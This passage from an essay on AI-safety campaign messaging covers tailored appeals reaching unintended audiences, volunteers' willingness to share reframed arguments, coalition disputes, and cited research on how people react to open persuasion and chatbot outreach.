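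unintended viewers ÷ intended viewers > g ÷ h

Suppose a message written for churchgoers raises support among them by 4 percentage points (g = 4) and lowers it by 2 points among other people who see it (h = 2). If 10,000 churchgoers see it, it gains 400 supporters. It loses as many once 20,000 other people have seen it, or two for each churchgoer, and does net harm beyond that.

For the Republican Williams, the 2011 figures imply that the promise gained about 23 points among born-again Christians and lost about 30 among everyone else. The loss would cancel the gain if about three other people saw the promise for every four born-again Christians who did. Born-again Christians made up 32% of the sample, so there were about two other people for each of them. The promise would therefore have hurt Williams in an ad that everyone saw, though it would have helped him in a letter that only born-again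 Christians opened.

Hersh and Schaffner measured those gains and losses against a general promise. A campaign that measures its own against silence will get a limit that is too generous, because it could have sent everybody a good general message instead. If that message gains b points with all viewers, the tailored one does better only when:

unintended viewers ÷ intended viewers < (g − b) ÷ (h + b)

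With b = 3, the churchgoers' message can afford only one unintended viewer for every five intended ones, instead of two for each.

Inaccurate lists can send tailored messages to the wrong people even if nobody forwards them. Hersh estimated that 25% of the people campaigns target as Latino don't identify that way. Hersh, who is married and Jewish, also looked himself up in a voter database that campaigns use and found himself listed as an unmarried Protestant.

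Williams promised to work for a particular group, so voters outside it had reason to think he would neglect them. A warning about AI may well provoke less anger than he did, because a leaflet can tell churchgoers that human life is sacred without promising churches anything.

*Costly Values* (Peterson and Simonovits, 2017) varied how a politician justified a position on taxes. In two experiments, the justifications changed support only slightly among their intended audiences and could reduce it among others. *Persuasive Political Targeting* (Druckman, 2023) describes an experiment by Flores and Coppock that used identical ads in Spanish and English. The Spanish version raised support for candidates among bilingual people and lowered it among people who spoke only English. Evidently, some people object to signs that a message is meant for somebody else, even when its content is the same.

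On the other hand, when Voelkel and colleagues had a progressive candidate appeal to patriotism and family, any losses among liberals were small enough to be due to chance. Nobody knows where a reframed AI warning would fall between these results. A campaign can find out by testing each message on both its intended audience and outsiders in the same survey. If outsiders also become more supportive, it does no harm for them to see the message.

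### Supporters who won't pass it on

Few people think of arguing in their opponents' moral terms. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla describe two studies in which Feinberg and Willer asked people to write something to persuade the other side. Fewer than 10% appealed to the other side's values.

People are more willing to use a reframed argument when someone else has written it. Feinberg and Willer later showed 171 liberals and 105 conservatives a reframed argument and an ordinary one. Sixty-four percent of the liberals and 85% of the conservatives thought the reframed one would persuade opponents better. Among those who thought so, 80% of the liberals and 94% of the conservatives said they would use it. So only about half of all the liberals, but 80% of all the conservatives, thought the reframed argument would work better and said they would use it.

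Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla then asked 249 American liberals who cared about the environment to imagine running a workshop for local conservatives. Seventy-three percent chose to open with a message in conservative terms over a nearly identical one in liberal terms because they thought it would work. Those who chose the liberal message wanted to stay true to their own values. On average, both groups felt that the liberal message was more consistent with their integrity.

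A liberal can use conservative language fairly safely at a workshop for conservatives, since few friends will see it. Gamez-Djokic, Mooijman and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating ideological divides in digital spaces*, asked people whether they would share such language on social media. *Liberals hesitate to share progressive causes framed with conservative moral language* (Dolan, 2026) describes five online experiments. Two, with 378 and 392 participants, used messages about abortion. In two larger ones, 1,468 people judged a message against separating immigrant families, and 922 judged one in favor of stronger border control.

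Liberals were less willing to share a message for abortion rights when it was framed around family, social order and spiritual purity than when it was framed around rights and harm. They also supported the message against family separation less when it appealed to authority and national integrity. Conservatives were about equally willing to promote conservative causes in either kind of language.

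The fifth experiment, with 389 people, suggested a reason. Liberals thought that sharing conservative moral language would spread conservative values, and those who thought so most strongly were the least willing to share it, though this correlation doesn't show that the belief caused their reluctance.

Conservatives may have seemed relaxed about sharing either version because many of them value care and fairness as well as loyalty and authority, so both versions used values they already held. The sharing decisions were also hypothetical, and Dolan gives no effect sizes, so liberals' reluctance could be strong or slight.

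It could still matter for AI, because Democrats have become the more worried party and many volunteers will be liberals. If a reframed message moves each reader by 4 points and a plain one by 3, volunteers would have to share the reframed message more than three-quarters as often as the plain one for it to do more good.

The easiest remedy is to let volunteers choose which version to share. A campaign can give them a plain version as well as the tailored ones, and ask conservatives to write and post the conservative one. A liberal who finds that version embarrassing shouldn't have to share it, and probably wouldn't be very convincing if they did.

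### Different reasons or different promises

A campaign can tell a trade unionist that a testing law makes companies answer to the public, and a churchgoer that it protects human life. Both reasons can be true of the same law. But if the campaign tells the unionist that the law will save jobs and an investor that it will never delay a release, it is promising effects the law may not have.

A campaign can also mislead people without saying anything false. A leaflet might open with a truck driver who lost his job to a machine and close with a call to test AI models. Even if every sentence were accurate, a reader would reasonably conclude that testing protects drivers' jobs.

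A proposal from Trippenbach and colleagues carries this risk. They want campaigns to mobilize people over jobs and children, partly to win rules that also prevent catastrophe. They argue that politicians won't stand up to the AI industry until voters care more about AI, and that warnings about extinction haven't achieved this. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their lives. Online searches for "AI regulation", by contrast, rose in August 2025 when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots.

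Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they borrowed this psychology from other subjects without testing it on AI. Events since they published in November 2025 also raise doubts about it. Navigator Research's polls showed AI rising quickly among the public's priorities in the autumn of 2026, amid warnings about rogue AI agents. The rise had several possible causes, but it's hard to reconcile with the idea that people ignore talk of catastrophe.

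The best defense of starting with present harms is that many of the institutions that could deal with them could also deal with larger dangers. Anger over a teenager's suicide could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which officials could later use against those dangers. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this to how separate worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy security grew into a lasting environmental agenda. They also warn that a campaign could stall at shallow fixes, such as age limits on chatbots, or provoke the industry into dismissing the whole subject as a moral panic.

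How much a victory helps against catastrophe depends on the rule:

| Rule a campaign might win | Would it help prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|
| Age limits on chatbots | No, because adults could still misuse a dangerous model and it could still escape |
| Mandatory reports of layoffs caused by AI | No, though they would show how fast companies are automating |
| Liability for harm to children | Only if courts or lawmakers extend it, and no company could pay for the largest disasters |
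| Safety tests before release | Yes, if testers look for dangerous abilities and someone can block the release |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes, if it covers employees who report any serious danger |

Shared institutions are easier to defend as a source of legal power than of expertise. An agency with the power to block the release of an AI model to protect children would still need biologists and secure testing facilities before it could check whether the model helps people make bioweapons.

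For someone who cares only about preventing catastrophe, the indirect route is the better bet if:

chance of winning the popular law × chance that it covers catastrophic dangers > chance of winning a law aimed at them directly

If a campaign about children had a 40% chance of success and a campaign about catastrophe had a 15% chance, the children's law would need a better than 37.5% chance of covering catastrophic dangers for the children's campaign to be the more likely way to get that coverage. The 40% and 15% are guesses for illustration, and protecting children is worth something in itself. Campaigners can make the children's law more likely to cover catastrophic dangers by writing tests for dangerous abilities into the first draft of the bill instead of trying to add them later.

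Parents might also feel used. A mother who joins to protect her son from chatbots, then learns that the organizers care mainly about extinction, may wonder what else they left out, and the campaign's opponents will readily tell her. Stating both aims on the first leaflet would prevent this. Some parents would lose interest, but losing them early would do less damage than losing them in the week before a vote. The campaign may not lose much support by being open, since people in Metson's petition experiment responded better to a tailored email when it was labeled as tailored.

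### What allies fall out over

People who agree that AI is dangerous can still disagree sharply about what to do. In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to pause training the most powerful AI systems for at least six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned for years that AI could kill everyone, refused to sign because the letter asked for too little. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and other critics of the industry objected that it dwelt on hypothetical dangers while companies were already harming people.

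Other disputes concern particular rules. In 2024, California lawmakers considered SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophe. Mozilla, which campaigns for trustworthy AI, worried about the bill's effects on open-source developers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group and natural ally against AI surveillance, has long opposed child safety laws that make websites check visitors' ages, because adults would lose privacy too.

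Money from AI companies also divides groups that want stronger AI rules. In 2026, Guardrails Alliance tried to make AI industry money a political liability, while Public First was spending money from Anthropic.

Tailored messages can hide such disagreements until a bill forces people to take sides. But a single message that tries to include everyone can also strain a coalition. Druckman describes a study by Bonilla and Tillery in which messages that tied the Black Lives Matter movement to Black feminists and LGBTQ+ people reduced mobilization overall, particularly among Black men.

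A coalition can reduce the strain by agreeing on a short demand and letting members disagree openly about the rest. The *Pro-Human AI Declaration* did something like this by letting a group sign with reservations. Groups that all want independent tests before release can keep arguing about open models, as long as they first settle whether the testing law covers those models.

### How people react to open persuasion

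People may dislike a campaign for trying to persuade them at all. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) tested this with 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain. Each participant named a political or social issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign that took a different position on it. The study randomly varied whether the campaign aimed to inform people or persuade them, and whether it used a human or a chatbot. The table shows how far each change moved people's answers on seven-point scales.

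| Reaction | Persuading instead of informing (US) | Same (UK) | Chatbot instead of human (US) | Same (UK) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outreach threatens my freedom | +0.87 | +0.79 | +0.19 | +0.27 |
| Outreach is acceptable | −0.50 | −0.57 | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| Outreach has a positive impact | −0.30 | −0.31 | −0.44 | −0.31 |
| I would avoid future campaign contact | +0.42 | +0.56 | +0.38 | +0.50 |
| Negative view of the organization | +0.38 | +0.40 | +0.55 | +0.48 |
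| I would take part | −0.18 | −0.23 | +0.02 | −0.03 |

In the last row, only the British drop of 0.23 was clearly more than chance. The other effects were modest but consistent across both countries. Open persuasion, for example, lowered acceptability among Americans by about a third of a standard deviation. The penalties for being a chatbot and for trying to persuade did not make each other worse, although Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had expected people to react especially badly to a chatbot that did both.

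Participants only imagined the contact, and they imagined it coming from opponents. Most Americans already favor rules for AI, so they might object less to a campaign for a testing law. The study also didn't compare tailored messages with general ones, and tailoring could make the intent to persuade more obvious or make the message feel more like a conversation.

A campaign that wants a law would do better to say so and then give information that readers can check. Calling its persuasion "information" because people prefer information would be dishonest, and readers who noticed could trust the group even less.

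Participants who saw AI as risky reacted worst to outreach by chatbot. In both countries, each extra point of worry on a seven-point scale added about 0.2 to the chatbot's effect on avoiding future contact. A group that used chatbots to warn about AI could therefore put off the people most likely to agree with it.

### Messages fit for anyone to read

A campaign can reduce most of these problems by giving every audience the same public core claim. A campaign for a testing law might say, "Independent testers should examine the most powerful AI models before release, and the law should block any model that could help kill large numbers of people or escape human control." Its leaflets for churchgoers and for trade unionists would both include those words, then give different reasons for agreeing.

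The campaign could publish all its leaflets on one web page, along with a list of its funders and other aims. Writers who know that a unionist may read the churchgoers' leaflet have a reason to leave out anything that would insult her or contradict the leaflet written for unionists. They don't have to make every line appeal to everyone, because a unionist can find an appeal to the sacredness of life unpersuasive without feeling deceived.

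Before printing, the campaign should show each leaflet to both audiences and ask readers whether they support the law and what they think it would do. The first answer shows how much support the campaign would lose if the leaflet reached the audience it wasn't written for. The second can show that a leaflet is misleading, even when everyone likes it. If a third of the truck drivers who read theirs wrongly say the law would stop companies from replacing them, the campaign should rewrite it, however many support the law.
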